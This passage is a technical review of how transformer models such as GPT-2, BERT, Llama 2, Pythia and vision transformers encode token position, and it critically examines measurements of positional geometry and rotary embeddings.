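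With $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the unwanted part can reach 0.41, which changes the unnormalised weight by a factor of up to 1.5. With $s = 5$, the factor can reach 7.8. These are worst cases, but $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is optimistic. It is close to the published cosine for GPT-2, which is probably an average and covers only context means, whereas the theorem requires the maximum over whole contextual remainders.

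The sparsity assumption doesn't fit the proposed weights either, because a full diagonal is not a sum of a few terms. An extended version of the theorem allows independent random noise in $W$, but the cancelling "noise" in a real head is not independent. The extension also has a failure probability of order $N_c N_p\, e^{-\varepsilon^2 d}$, where $N_c$ and $N_p$ are the numbers of content and positional vectors and $d$ is the size of the hidden state. Ignoring constants, this exceeds one for 6,400 texts, 512 positions and GPT-2's 768 dimensions unless $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.14. Theorem 2 therefore describes a possible benefit of near-orthogonality, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has that benefit or that training produces near-orthogonality because of it.

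### Does a smooth curve make attention local?

Many attention heads focus on recent tokens. The common explanation is that nearby words are the most useful for prediction. Song and Zhong suggest that smoothness also contributes, because a position–position term that is highest at the current token and changes gradually must also give nearby tokens high scores.

The position–position terms in GPT-2 are smooth, with 99.9% of their energy in the ten slowest waves. Those waves also hold 91.2% of the energy in the full table of scores, but a single wave accounts for 84.0%. If that is the flat wave, it adds the same constant to every score, which does not change the softmax output. The other slow waves would then account for only about 45% of the remaining energy.

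Song and Zhong next checked where the position–position term peaks. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the term peaked at the current token for over 80% of positions. They added the global mean to the positional parts for this check because doing so helped the heads meet this condition.

A head could produce this result without matching nearby positions. The causal mask makes the current token the last one available, so if a head's positional term simply rises with the key's position, the current token always has the highest score. If the term rose in some heads and fell in others at random, about half the heads would pass the test. The mean can create such a slope, because $\mu^\top W\,\text{pos}_s$ depends on the key's position but not on the query. One could rule out this explanation by ignoring the mask and checking whether the score also falls at positions after the current one.

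A slope towards recent tokens would still make attention more local, so the practical claim may still hold. But smooth terms are poorly suited to picking out a single neighbour. If the score is a cosine wave with an amplitude of 100 that peaks at the current token and completes one cycle in 512 positions, the attention weight falls to half its peak only after about ten tokens. Sharper attention requires waves with shorter periods, a steeper slope or a contribution from content. The check is also correlational. Dong and colleagues removed positional vectors from queries and keys, which is closer to a causal test.

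### Why RoPE complicates the split

In a RoPE model, a rotation that depends on distance sits between the query and the key. The content–content term becomes

$$r_t^\top W_q\, R_{s-t}\, W_k^\top r_s$$

up to the usual constant. Two tokens with the same contextual remainders now get a different score when they are further apart. Even if the hidden states had no positional part at all, attention could still depend on position. There is also no single $W$ to examine for a positional block and a diagonal, because the combined matrix changes with distance.

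Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the score in a form that makes the mixing visible. RoPE treats each pair of numbers in a query or key as a clock hand. If the hands of pair $i$ have lengths $a_i$ and $b_i$ and angles $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ before rotation, and the pair turns by $\theta_i$ per position, the score is

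$$\sum_i a_i b_i \cos\big((s-t)\theta_i + \beta_i - \alpha_i\big)$$

The lengths and angles come from the hidden states, so content determines how strongly a pair responds and at which distance it responds most. If a pair turns ten degrees per position, its contribution peaks for a key three tokens back when $\beta_i - \alpha_i$ is 30 degrees, and six tokens back when the difference is 60 degrees. *LLM Biases* (2026) notes that this makes it difficult to isolate a clean positional factor, and uses an approximation instead.

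Gopalakrishnan and colleagues think the mixing does harm. They tested models on finding the character a given number of places to the left or right of a specified letter in a string. A model with RoPE reached 11% accuracy, while one with their alternative, PoPE, reached 95%. In PoPE, content sets only the lengths and position sets the angles, apart from a fixed adjustment. The difference was much smaller on ordinary text, where models of 774 million parameters had a perplexity of 15.85 with RoPE and 15.45 with PoPE.

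Gu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that the same mixing can help. They divide position encodings into additive ones, which add position to the hidden states or the scores, and multiplicative ones such as RoPE. For RoPE, they write the score as the sum of the four terms, multiplied by a factor that depends only on distance. This is a useful sketch, but the equation is wrong because RoPE rotates different pairs of dimensions at different speeds, so the effect of distance depends on the content. Suppose one pair contributes 1 to the score before rotation and another contributes −1. The formula gives 0 at every distance. But if the first pair turns by ten degrees per position and the second by one, the true score at a distance of nine is cos 90° − cos 9°, or about −0.99.

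In their main experiment, they trained six-layer transformers on random sequences containing marked "trigger" words. One task was to classify the distance between two trigger words, which requires both content and position. The other was to count trigger words, which doesn't depend on position. They also tested multi-head latent attention, which combines a rotated and an unrotated score in each head.

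| | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| NoPE | 3.5% | 77.7% |
| Multi-head latent attention | 88.3% | 97.4% |

RoPE did best on the distance task, but a model with the fixed position vectors of the 2017 design came second, so the task doesn't require multiplication. RoPE's success here is compatible with its failure in the experiment by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. In the distance task, a model can learn particular angles for a limited set of trigger words, but their task combines any letter with any offset, which is harder if each letter shifts the preferred distance. This explanation is an inference, and nobody appears to have run both tasks on the same models.

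Gu and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time. In the RoPE model trained on distances, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other had almost no effect. They call this the single-head deposit pattern. The pattern did not appear in the NoPE model or on the counting task. Using RoPE in only one or two of the 16 heads was enough for near-optimal accuracy on the distance task, though in some models that used RoPE in only some heads, the critical head appeared in the second or third layer instead. They argue that the pattern is inherent in RoPE, but their proof relies on idealised assumptions about training.

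Attention in large language models separates position from content less sharply. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, classify heads by swapping tokens rather than by using the four-term expansion. A head is positional if its attention stays at the same places after the swap, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens. They prove that a head can be both only if it attends equally to all earlier tokens. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, which all use RoPE, symbolic heads relied on slowly turning pairs and positional heads on moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs were associated with nearly uniform attention. This differs somewhat from *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), which found that positional heads in Gemma 7B use the fastest pairs.

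Gu and colleagues also tested whether a RoPE model uses absolute position vectors when given them. They added these vectors at the input, then removed them from the hidden states at each layer in turn. After the second layer, this did no more damage than removing random vectors of the same length. In a model with these position vectors but no RoPE, removing them continued to do more damage than removing random ones. They conclude that RoPE suppresses positional directions in the hidden states, but the experiment tested only the directions of the input vectors. The layers could have moved position information into other directions, which averaging the hidden states at each layer would detect.

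## Does the positional part persist from layer to layer?

Song and Zhong measured the relative norm of the positional part at each layer. This measure compares the strongest positional direction with the strongest direction in all the hidden states. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, GPT-2's relative norm stays close to 1 from the input to layer 8, where it is 0.974. It falls to 0.841, 0.631 and 0.480 over the next three layers, and to 0.075 at layer 12, the last.

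BERT and BLOOM follow a different course:

| Relative norm | Column 0 (input) | Column 5 | Column 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.075 |
| BERT | 0.465 | 0.977 | 0.596 |
| BLOOM | 0.012 | 0.342 | 0.589 |

Only GPT-2 starts with a dominant positional part and keeps it through most of the network. BERT's positional part is weaker at the input and becomes dominant by layer 5. BLOOM's is no larger at the input than sampling error alone would produce, so the layers must create the positional part that appears later.

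GPT-2 and BERT have 12 layers, so the last column is the output of their last layer. BLOOM has 24 layers, and Song and Zhong do not state which of them the 13 columns show. If the columns stop at layer 12, the value of 0.589 comes from the middle of the network, and the value at the output is not reported. If they show every second layer, column 5 is layer 10, and BLOOM, unlike GPT-2, still has a strong positional part at its output.

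### What a relative norm near 1 means

Let $H$ be the table of all centred hidden states, $P$ the table of positional parts, with each one repeated for every text, and $R$ the table of contextual remainders. For any direction $u$,

$$\|Hu\|^2 = \|Pu\|^2 + \|Ru\|^2$$

The remainders average to zero at every position, so there is no cross term and the relative norm $\rho$ cannot exceed 1. If $u$ is the strongest positional direction, position accounts for at least $\rho^2$ of the squared length along it. At layer 8 of GPT-2, that is 95%, and no other direction in the hidden states has much more squared length than $u$.

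A value near 1 does not mean that position makes up most of the total. Suppose position accounts for only 10% of the squared length in a 768-dimensional model, with a stable rank of 1.9, while the other 90% spreads evenly over all dimensions. The strongest positional direction then has 5.3% of the total squared length from position and only 0.1% from everything else, which gives a relative norm of 0.99. In the worked example with two texts, position makes up 33% of the total, but the relative norm is only 0.54 because the strongest direction is the one that separates the texts. The general relation is

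$$\text{position's share of the total} = \rho^2 \times \frac{\text{stable rank of } P}{\text{stable rank of } H}$$

This relation also suggests that BERT's relative norm may rise because its layers concentrate positional energy in fewer directions, without increasing the total. The stable rank of its positional parts falls from 9.2 at the input to about 2, so the strongest direction's share of that energy rises from 11% to about half. If the total positional energy and the largest singular value of $H$ stayed the same, this concentration alone would raise the relative norm from 0.465 to almost 1.

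### Do residual connections explain the persistence?

Song and Zhong reject the simplest explanation for GPT-2's persistent curve, which is that the position vectors added at the input carry through the layers. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so these vectors stay in the sum unless a later layer cancels them. But using random tokens as input, Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's hidden states grow about 110-fold in length and that those at layer 0 are nearly orthogonal to those at later layers.

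The near-orthogonality is weak evidence against persistence. Suppose the input vector has length 1 and the layers add a vector of length 110 at right angles to it. The cosine between the input and the result is 0.009, although the result still contains the entire input vector.

The growth in length is a better argument, because a position vector of fixed size would become negligible among hidden states 110 times as long and could not keep the relative norm near 1. But the length of a whole hidden state includes the global mean, which the relative norm leaves out. If most of the growth is in the mean, the positional part may have grown far less than 110-fold. Song and Zhong's plots of GPT-2 do show the positional part growing with depth.

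The global mean can also make the cosine between hidden states at different layers small, even when the positional direction is preserved. Suppose a hidden state at the input has a positional part and a token part, both of length 1 and at right angles. At a later layer, the positional part points the same way but has length 10, the token part has length 10 in an unrelated direction, and the global mean has length 100 in another. The cosine between the two hidden states is only 0.07, although the positional direction has not changed.

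Comparing the positional parts themselves avoids these problems. One could take the strongest positional directions at two layers and measure how much the subspaces they span overlap. If the layers simply copied the original signal, the overlap would be high and the positional parts would stay the same length. If the layers amplified it, the overlap would stay high but the lengths would grow. A low overlap would mean that the layers had written position into new directions. The Gram matrix of cosines doesn't distinguish these cases, because rotating all the positional parts together leaves every cosine the same.

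### A second position code in GPT-2

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, made this kind of comparison for the early layers of the smallest GPT-2. They studied five attention heads, four in the second layer and one in the third, whose outputs vary strongly with position. To remove the effect of the current token, they subtracted each head's average output for that token. A linear fit on GPT-2's position vectors explained 61% to 67% of the remaining variance.

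These five heads add a second position code, mostly in directions that the original position vectors do not use. Over positions 8 to 191, ten directions contain 99.8% of the variance of the original vectors. The heads put between 0.2% and 18.8% of their positional output into those ten directions, compared with about 1.3% for unrelated vectors. If the heads only amplified the original vectors, their positional output would lie in the same directions. This output is between about 1 and 1.9 times as large as the original vectors.

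Three of the heads do this by attending to the beginning-of-sequence token. Its value vector is fixed, but the attention it receives changes smoothly with position, decreasing in two of the heads and increasing in the third. Each head therefore adds a fixed vector multiplied by a smooth function of position, plus a smaller contribution from nearby tokens. The result is again a smooth, nearly two-dimensional curve.

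Rewriting of this sort could explain how the shape persists while the directions change. Let $p_t$ be the positional part at the input, and suppose a layer adds $Ap_t$, where $A$ turns the whole curve into unused directions without changing its size. The new inner products are

$$(p_s + Ap_s)\cdot(p_t + Ap_t) = 2\,p_s\cdot p_t$$

If a layer adds a copy of the positional part, equal in size but in new directions, the cosines in the Gram matrix and the stable rank stay the same. But the cosine between the old and new positional part at each position is only 0.71, and eight more such copies from later layers would lower it to 0.32. GPT-2's heads follow this pattern only roughly, because each one also stretches some parts of the text and compresses others. The positional part can still stay smooth, because neighbouring positions have similar vectors and a layer that responds gradually to its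 input will give them similar outputs.

Adler and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the second code. They identified 20 directions that contain most of it and removed them from the five heads' outputs, leaving the original position vectors in place. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 0.0117 overall, and rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028. Attention patterns changed most in the third layer and progressively less in later layers. Removing the same directions from other heads in the second layer raised the loss by 0.0003, and removing 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011.

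Adler and colleagues conclude that later heads rely on the new code and that the original cannot replace it. The controls support the claim that these directions matter, but the overall effect is small, equivalent to about 1.2% higher perplexity. GPT-2 evidently still performs quite well with the original code and whatever other position information remains. It is also unclear how cleanly the new code separates position from content. They describe the heads' output as almost purely positional and cite fits that explain 90% to 99% of its variance, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 61% to 67%.

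The feed-forward networks rewrite position as well. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, passed each position vector $p_t$ through the feed-forward network of the first layer and added the result to the original:

$$e_t = p_t + \text{FFN}(p_t)$$

They compared $e_t$ with the change that adding $p_t$ to a real token vector makes at this step, using 300 texts of 40 tokens. The median cosine was above 0.82 at every position, so this simple formula captures most of the positional signal that leaves the network. For the first token, they also compared $e_t$ with the change after the whole first layer, including attention and normalisation, and the median cosine was 0.76.

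They then swapped the position signals of the first two tokens after the first layer. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text give the first token an average of 56.3% of their attention in layers 4 to 11. Swapping the original vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$ barely changed this average, to 55.7%, but swapping the transformed vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ cut it to 3.5%. GPT-2's attention sink therefore depends on the transformed signal. This test concerns only the attention sink, and Song and Zhong left the first token out of their averages, so it does not show that later layers treat every position the same way. Ran-Milo and colleagues did observe that later feed-forward networks transform the position vectors in a similar but weaker way.

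These experiments support Song and Zhong's conclusion better than their own cosines do. GPT-2 starts producing new versions of the position signal within its first few layers, so an unchanged copy of the input cannot fully explain why the signal persists. Residual connections still contribute by carrying each new version forward to the layers that use it. No study appears to have compared the positional subspaces across all 12 layers, so it is unknown whether the curve at layer 8 still lies in the directions written by the second and third layers.

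### Why does position fade in the last layers?

Song and Zhong suggest that the last layer no longer needs position because the model predicts tokens directly from it. GPT-2 scores each candidate token by the inner product of its vector with the final hidden state, so a positional part left in that state would raise or lower the scores of certain tokens at a given position in every text. This would usually make the predictions worse, since most positions in a window contain a similar mix of words.

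This argument has a gap, because GPT-2's position vectors lie mainly in directions where its token vectors barely vary, as Simon's comparison of the input tables showed. GPT-2 uses the same token vectors to score its predictions, so a positional part in those directions would shift all the scores by similar amounts, and softmax cancels a shift that is equal for all of them. The direct effect on the scores would therefore give training little reason to erase the positional part. A large positional part could still do harm, because GPT-2 normalises the hidden state to a standard size before scoring, which would shrink the part that distinguishes between words.

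The final normalisation may remove some of the positional part. It multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor, and small factors on the coordinates that contain position would shrink the positional part. Widely used software for running GPT-2 returns the last hidden state with this normalisation applied and the earlier ones without it. If Song and Zhong used that output, the drop from 0.480 to 0.075 reflects both the last layer and the normalisation. Measuring the relative norm immediately before and after the normalisation would separate the two effects.

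The decline from layer 9 to layer 11 probably has a different cause. The relative norm is a ratio, so it also falls when content grows faster than position. The positional parts in Song and Zhong's plots grow with depth, so content may be growing even faster in these layers. That would fit a network that builds up its prediction gradually, but confirming it would require the absolute sizes of the positional parts and the remainders at each layer.

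The positional part is still present at layer 12, where GPT-2's value of 0.075 is six times what sampling error alone would give. It is very weak, however, because the squared length along the strongest positional direction is only 0.6% of that along the strongest direction overall.

BERT's last layer has a much larger relative norm, 0.596, although BERT also predicts words from it. One difference is that BERT passes its last hidden states through another small network before scoring words, and this network could remove the positional part. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another. Either difference might explain the gap, but no experiment appears to have tested them.

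In 2026, Lequeu and colleagues tested one of the encoders they had trained, a six-layer model with learned position vectors. They used a probe, a simple model trained to predict a token's position from its hidden state. The probe explained 99% of the variation in position in the early layers, but much less in the last layer (34% according to their text and 24% according to their table of results). They attribute the loss partly to the training task of filling in missing words.

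Their model with separate coordinates for position and meaning supports this explanation. It predicts words using only the 720 coordinates for meaning, so the task puts no direct pressure on the other 48, which retain position. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction task, because this model also limits how the two kinds of information mix in every layer and has a separate mechanism for relative position. One could isolate that effect by training two models that differ only in whether they use the positional coordinates to score words.

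## Does the same geometry appear in rotary models?

Song and Zhong measured one language model with rotary position embeddings, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its numbers look very different from GPT-2's, where the relative norm starts near 1 and the stable rank is about 1.9. Song and Zhong report these values for Llama 2 on computer code, web pages and Wikipedia articles:

| | Code | Web pages | Wikipedia |
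|---|---|---|---|
| Relative norm, column 0 (input) | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Relative norm, column 1 | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Relative norm, column 11 | 0.227 | 0.154 | 0.076 |
| Relative norm, column 12 | 0.183 | 0.148 | 0.191 |
| Stable rank, column 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank, column 11 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Stable rank, column 12 | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.30 |

Llama 2 has 32 layers, and Song and Zhong do not say which layers the 13 columns show. The values change abruptly in the last column, which suggests that it shows the model's output and that the other columns show layers selected from across the network.

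Llama 2 receives no position vectors at the input, so column 0 shows how large the relative norm gets without any positional signal. These values are two to three times what sampling error would give with 6,400 texts, perhaps because Song and Zhong used fewer texts for their largest model, or because some words are more common at certain places in a window. By column 1 the relative norm has risen almost eightfold on code and fourfold on web pages, but it has less than doubled on Wikipedia. Llama 2's hidden states therefore have a positional part, though the evidence from Wikipedia is weak until the last column.

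A stable rank that rounds to 1.00 is below 1.005, so the strongest direction holds more than 99.5% of the positional energy, compared with about 53% in GPT-2. A spiral needs at least two directions, so any spiral in these columns of Llama 2 is confined to the remaining half a percent. The estimated rank is still 8 to 11 in the same columns, but it is already 6 to 8 at the input.

### Could a few very long hidden states explain this?

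A few very long vectors can dominate an average, and the first token's hidden state is very long. Song and Zhong left that token out, so it cannot be the direct cause. But attention sinks can also form at later positions, which remain in the data, and these could dominate the average if their hidden states are long too. Apparently no one has published a test of this for Song and Zhong's measurements, so what follows is an inference from their tables.

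Suppose each text contains one token with a hidden state of enormous length $M$, which points in the same direction in every text. Let $p_t$ be the probability that this token is at position $t$. The average hidden state at position $t$ then includes $p_t$ times the long vector. If this term is much larger than everything else in the average, all the positional parts lie along one line and their stable rank is 1.00, as in Llama 2.

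The relative norm $\rho$ then depends only on how predictable the long token's position is. Along the shared direction, the squared deviations from the global mean add up to $M^2(1-1/T)$ per text, and the positional parts account for $M^2(\sum_t p_t^2 - 1/T)$ of this. Hence

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sum_t p_t^2 - 1/T}{1-1/T}$$

$\rho$ would be 1 if the long token were always at the same position, and 0 if it were equally likely to be anywhere in the window. Llama 2's values in column 1 correspond to a long token that is equally likely to be at any of the first 20 positions in code, the first 43 in web pages and the first 180 in Wikipedia articles. The first line break or full stop in a window might be distributed roughly like this, since lines of code are short, but 180 tokens seems late for the first full stop in a Wikipedia article.

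This explanation also fits the fact that the relative norm barely changes, rising by no more than 0.016 between columns 1 and 11. Once a layer has written a very long vector, it stays in the residual stream, and later layers add too little to change the ratio much. In GPT-2, however, the relative norm on web pages falls by about half over the same columns.

But the tables could also be explained by Llama 2 having a genuine position signal along one direction and a stronger direction, unrelated to position, that keeps the relative norm low. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, has a stable rank of only 1.2 to 1.4 in most columns after the input, so a single dominant direction also occurs outside rotary models. However, BLOOM may have the same problem with long hidden states.

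The last column allows a partial test of the long-vector explanation. If it shows Llama 2's output after the final normalisation, the hidden states there all have roughly the same length, so a few long ones can't dominate. The stable rank rises to between 1.17 and 1.44, as expected under that explanation, but one direction still holds 69% to 85% of the positional energy, more than the 61% in an ideal random walk. Some of the concentration therefore seems real, at least at the output.

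Under the long-vector explanation, a stable rank of 1.00 also doesn't by itself rule out a substantial spiral among the ordinary tokens, because that depends on how long the vector is. On web pages, half a percent of the positional energy lies outside the main direction. If the long vector is 100 times as long as a typical token's deviation from the mean, that half a percent comes to at most 0.2% of the ordinary tokens' total squared length. If the vector is 1,000 times as long, the limit is about 21%, which leaves room for such a spiral.

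A researcher could settle the matter by taking the median of each coordinate at each position instead of the mean, because a long vector that appears in fewer than half the texts barely moves a median. Scaling every hidden state to length one would also work. Ning and colleagues did this, and the rotary model they tested, LLaMa-7B, did not show GPT-2's helix. However, they used only 64 texts, so sampling error could have hidden a weak curve.

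### Position averages in the Pythia models

A newer estimate comes from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), a search for directions of the residual stream that language models need for copying. Three of the models are Pythia models, which use RoPE, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Wang gave each one 32 sequences of 128 tokens, a beginning-of-sequence token followed by 127 random ones, and averaged the hidden states halfway through the network at each position. Subtracting the overall mean gives a "positional matrix", which is the same as a table of positional parts. Because the tokens are random, word choice cannot produce differences between positions after the first.

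Wang then combined this matrix with the models' weights. The method uses the weights of all the attention heads and the input and output matrices to find the ten directions that these components read from and write to most strongly. It keeps the two whose alignment with the positional matrix is highest relative to their alignment with the token embeddings. In Pythia-160M, each of these two was at least 125 times as strongly aligned with the positional matrix as a random direction would be, while the other eight were at most 28 times as strongly aligned. The hidden states have 768 dimensions, so each of the two directions holds at least 125/768, or 16%, of the positional energy. Together they hold about a third, which suggests that the positional part has low rank.

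However, the first token, whose hidden state is the same in every sequence, stays in these averages and could account for much of this result. Wang found that the method selected the same two directions whether the matrix came from 4 or 128 sequences. This is surprising for ordinary positions, where an average over four sequences has an error of about half the spread. It would be expected if the matrix consists mostly of the first token's long, constant vector. Wang doesn't report how much of the matrix comes from the first position.

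To find out whether the models use the two directions, Wang removed them from the hidden state before every layer and before the final prediction. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first, and Wang measured how much of this advantage disappeared. The second number in each cell is the increase in loss on ordinary text:

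| Directions removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selected directions | 95.8%, +8.1 | 85.9%, +9.7 | 89.5%, +8.6 |
| Two strongest directions of the positional matrix | 32.1%, +4.2 | 87.9%, +6.5 | 68.1%, +9.3 |
| Two random directions | 3.0%, +0.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

Wang concludes that the selected directions are critical for copying. They clearly matter far more than random ones, but the loss rises by 8 to 10, which multiplies perplexity by between 3,000 and 16,000. At that point the model can no longer predict ordinary text at all, so its failure to copy is weak evidence that the directions are specific to copying. The same procedure gave much better evidence of a specific effect in the smallest GPT-2, where it destroyed 92.3% of the copying advantage and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 1.6.

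Removing the first token's direction should cause this kind of collapse. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 2's perplexity rose to more than 5,000 when the first tokens dropped out of its memory. The directions found by other methods support this explanation. Wang also took the plane of the two strongest principal components of the hidden states on ordinary text, and the plane of the two coordinates with the largest values. In Pythia-6.9B, the plane of selected directions contains a direction with a cosine of about 0.8 to each of these planes, and another with a similar cosine to the plane of the two strongest positional directions. A single very long vector could lead all four methods to similar directions, though in Pythia-2.8B the corresponding cosines are only 0.21 to 0.26.

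Removing the strongest positional directions also had very different effects in the two families. It raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.4 or less in the three GPT-2 models, compared with 4.2 to 9.3 in the Pythia models. This difference doesn't mean that rotary models depend more on position, because the directions came from different sources. For GPT-2, Wang took them from the table of position vectors at the input, and the network can rewrite that information in other directions. For Pythia, they came from a matrix that was taken at the middle layer and includes the first token. Repeating the Pythia experiment without the first position in the matrix would show how much of the damage comes from later positions.

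Wang's results support the existence of a positional part in Pythia but do not show its shape. A singular value spectrum, or a Gram matrix of positions 2 to 128, would have shown the shape and could have been computed from the same data.

### The same text at 64 positions

One can also place the same text at different positions and compare the hidden states, instead of averaging over many texts. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active per token. They wanted to know whether its predictions contain information about position that a smaller model could learn by imitating them. They cut an article about breakfast cereals to 2,048 tokens, including the markers for its beginning and end, and repeated it 64 times to fill a window of 131,072 tokens. Then they compared the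 hidden state of the last content token in each copy with that of the same token in the first copy.

The input vectors and the queries before rotation are identical in all the copies. After rotation, the queries differ, and their similarity to the first one rises and falls with distance instead of declining steadily. Huber and colleagues report that the hidden states drift further apart with each layer, again without a steady decline in similarity over distance. At the output, the ten most likely next tokens stay largely the same, but their probabilities and order fluctuate. Huber and colleagues present the layer results only as curves, without giving numbers for the size of the effect.

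The pattern in the rotated queries follows from the formula for RoPE and reveals nothing about the trained network. If the same query $q$ occurs at positions $m$ and $n$, and $a_i$ is the length of its $i$-th pair of numbers, the cosine after rotation is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i^2 \cos\big((m-n)\theta_i\big)}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle by which pair $i$ turns per position. A sum of cosines with different frequencies rises and falls for any query, including one made of random numbers.

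RoPE alone should not produce the differences between the copies' hidden states in this set-up. Huber and colleagues say that the copies do not attend to one another. The offsets between tokens are the same in every copy, so if each copy attends only to itself, its attention scores and first-layer outputs match those of the first copy. The second layer then starts from identical hidden states, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Llama 4 Scout also has layers with no position encoding, but these should not make the copies differ either.

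Something else must therefore separate the copies. The software may not have blocked attention between them in this test. Later copies would then have more text to attend to, and the experiment would measure a difference in context. Rounding error could also separate them, since it can grow with position if the software calculates rotation angles at low precision. Or the model could adjust its attention scores according to absolute position, as some models do to handle long texts. A useful control would run a single copy with nothing before it, once with position numbers starting at 1 and once with them starting at 100,001. Any difference between the two runs would have to come from rounding or from an explicit rule about absolute position.

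Even if the differences are real, one article is not enough to estimate the positional part of a hidden state. The state may change with position in a way specific to that article, and Song and Zhong's method would assign that change to the residual term. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and covers a single model. Their experiment shows that Llama 4 Scout's hidden states can differ between copies of a text, but not that they follow the same curve with position in different texts.

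### Absolute and rotary encodings in image models

The most direct comparison between the two encodings comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi et al., 2026) studies four models with learned absolute embeddings and four with RoPE, all using a grid of 14 by 14 patches. In the rotary models, half of the rotating pairs turn according to a patch's row and the other half according to its column.

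A sparse autoencoder was trained for each model with absolute embeddings to find out how that model stores position. This small network rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary, in this case 64 of 3,840 for each patch. Between 18 and 24 features per model responded mainly to a patch's row or column, whatever the image showed. In one model, nine of the ten row features each covered one or two adjacent rows, and the column features divided up the columns in the same way.

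Removing these features in the third of the model's 12 layers reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position to 22.9%, compared with 99.1% after removing an equal number of random features. But a sparse autoencoder reproduces hidden states imperfectly, and when Mannes and colleagues added back the part it had missed, accuracy rose to between 57% and 93% in the four models. So the 20 or so features contain much, but not all, of the positional information.

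This description is compatible with a smooth, low-dimensional curve. If position follows a curve, a dictionary can cover it with ten features that each respond to one stretch. But ten features do not imply ten dimensions, and Mannes and colleagues did not measure the rank of the position averages.

They found no comparable features in the rotary models. Their measure of row selectivity divides a feature's average activity in its strongest row by its average over the whole grid. A feature that responds equally everywhere scores 1, and one that responds in only one row scores 14. The selected features averaged between 5.2 and 9.8 in the models with absolute embeddings, while no feature exceeded 3.4 in the rotary ones. However, this comparison covers only two of the four rotary models, and the autoencoder distorted their hidden states more than those of the absolute models. The method could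 therefore have missed such features in rotary models.

Another measurement in the same study, which does not need an autoencoder, is the closest counterpart to GPT-2's smooth Gram matrix. Mannes and colleagues shuffled each image's contents among the positions so that neighbouring patches no longer looked alike. They then calculated the rank correlation between the similarity of two hidden states and the closeness of their positions on the grid. A value of 1 means that closer positions always have more similar hidden states. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.95 by the fifth layer in the four rotary models, and between 0.47 and 0.76 in the third layer in the models with absolute embeddings. Hidden states therefore change gradually with position in both groups, even though the rotary models show no such change at the input.

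The rotary models build this structure over several layers and can partly restore it. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and left them on in later layers, between 50% and 71% of the correlation returned by the last layer. When they removed the position features from the other models, the structure did not come back. In one model with both encodings, the added vectors provided the structure in the early layers and the rotations provided it in the later ones.

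That model also shows that being able to read position from a model does not necessarily mean the model can use it well. Turning off the rotations slightly raised a classifier's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered the model's accuracy at classifying images from 80.5% to 37.4%.

### How far do image models bear on language models?

The two kinds of model share the rotation formula and the residual stream, so the image results show that attention can turn relative rotations into a graded representation of absolute position. They also suggest that this requires a reference point, because RoPE provides only the offsets between tokens. In the image models, the edge of the grid served as that reference point. In the fifth layer, a classifier identified a patch's row or column with 95% to 100% accuracy at the edge, but only 14% to 56% at the centre.

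A patch in a 14-by-14 image grid is never more than six steps from an edge, but a token in a long document can be thousands of positions from the beginning, the only edge it can attend to under a causal mask. If accuracy falls with distance from an edge as it does in images, the positional part of a rotary language model should be clearest near the start of a text, though measurements on images can't confirm this.

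A larger difference is that the image models have no causal mask. The rotations are their only source of position, and classifiers' accuracy fell to chance when Mannes and colleagues switched off all the rotations. A language model can still get positional information from its causal mask, as models without any position encoding do. The image study therefore provides little evidence about how much of the positional part in Llama 2 or Pythia depends on RoPE.

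Even the image models with absolute embeddings may not behave like language models with absolute embeddings. Mannes and colleagues report that these image models write position once and then carry it forward. In GPT-2, attention heads in the second and third layers write a second position code, mostly in new directions. The count of 20 features and the failure to recover after their removal therefore may not hold for GPT-2.

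### Which of the four properties carry over?

Rotary models have a positional part. The Llama 2 averages rise above their input level, the Pythia averages align strongly with a few directions, and the rotary image models represent position gradually. Each measurement is open to doubt, but they use different methods, and a few long hidden states could explain only some of the results. The size of the positional part is less clear. In Llama 2, the relative norm is far below that of GPT-2's early layers, which could mean either that the positional signal is weak or that a direction unrelated to position is very strong.

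Low rank probably carries over to rotary models too, though the stable rank of 1.00 overstates the evidence. The last column of the Llama 2 table is better evidence, if it does show normalised outputs. None of these measurements supports the spiral. In Llama 2, one direction accounts for most of the positional variation, leaving little that could form a spiral. The Pythia study did not examine shape, and a correlation between similarity and distance on an image grid would be high for many smooth surfaces.

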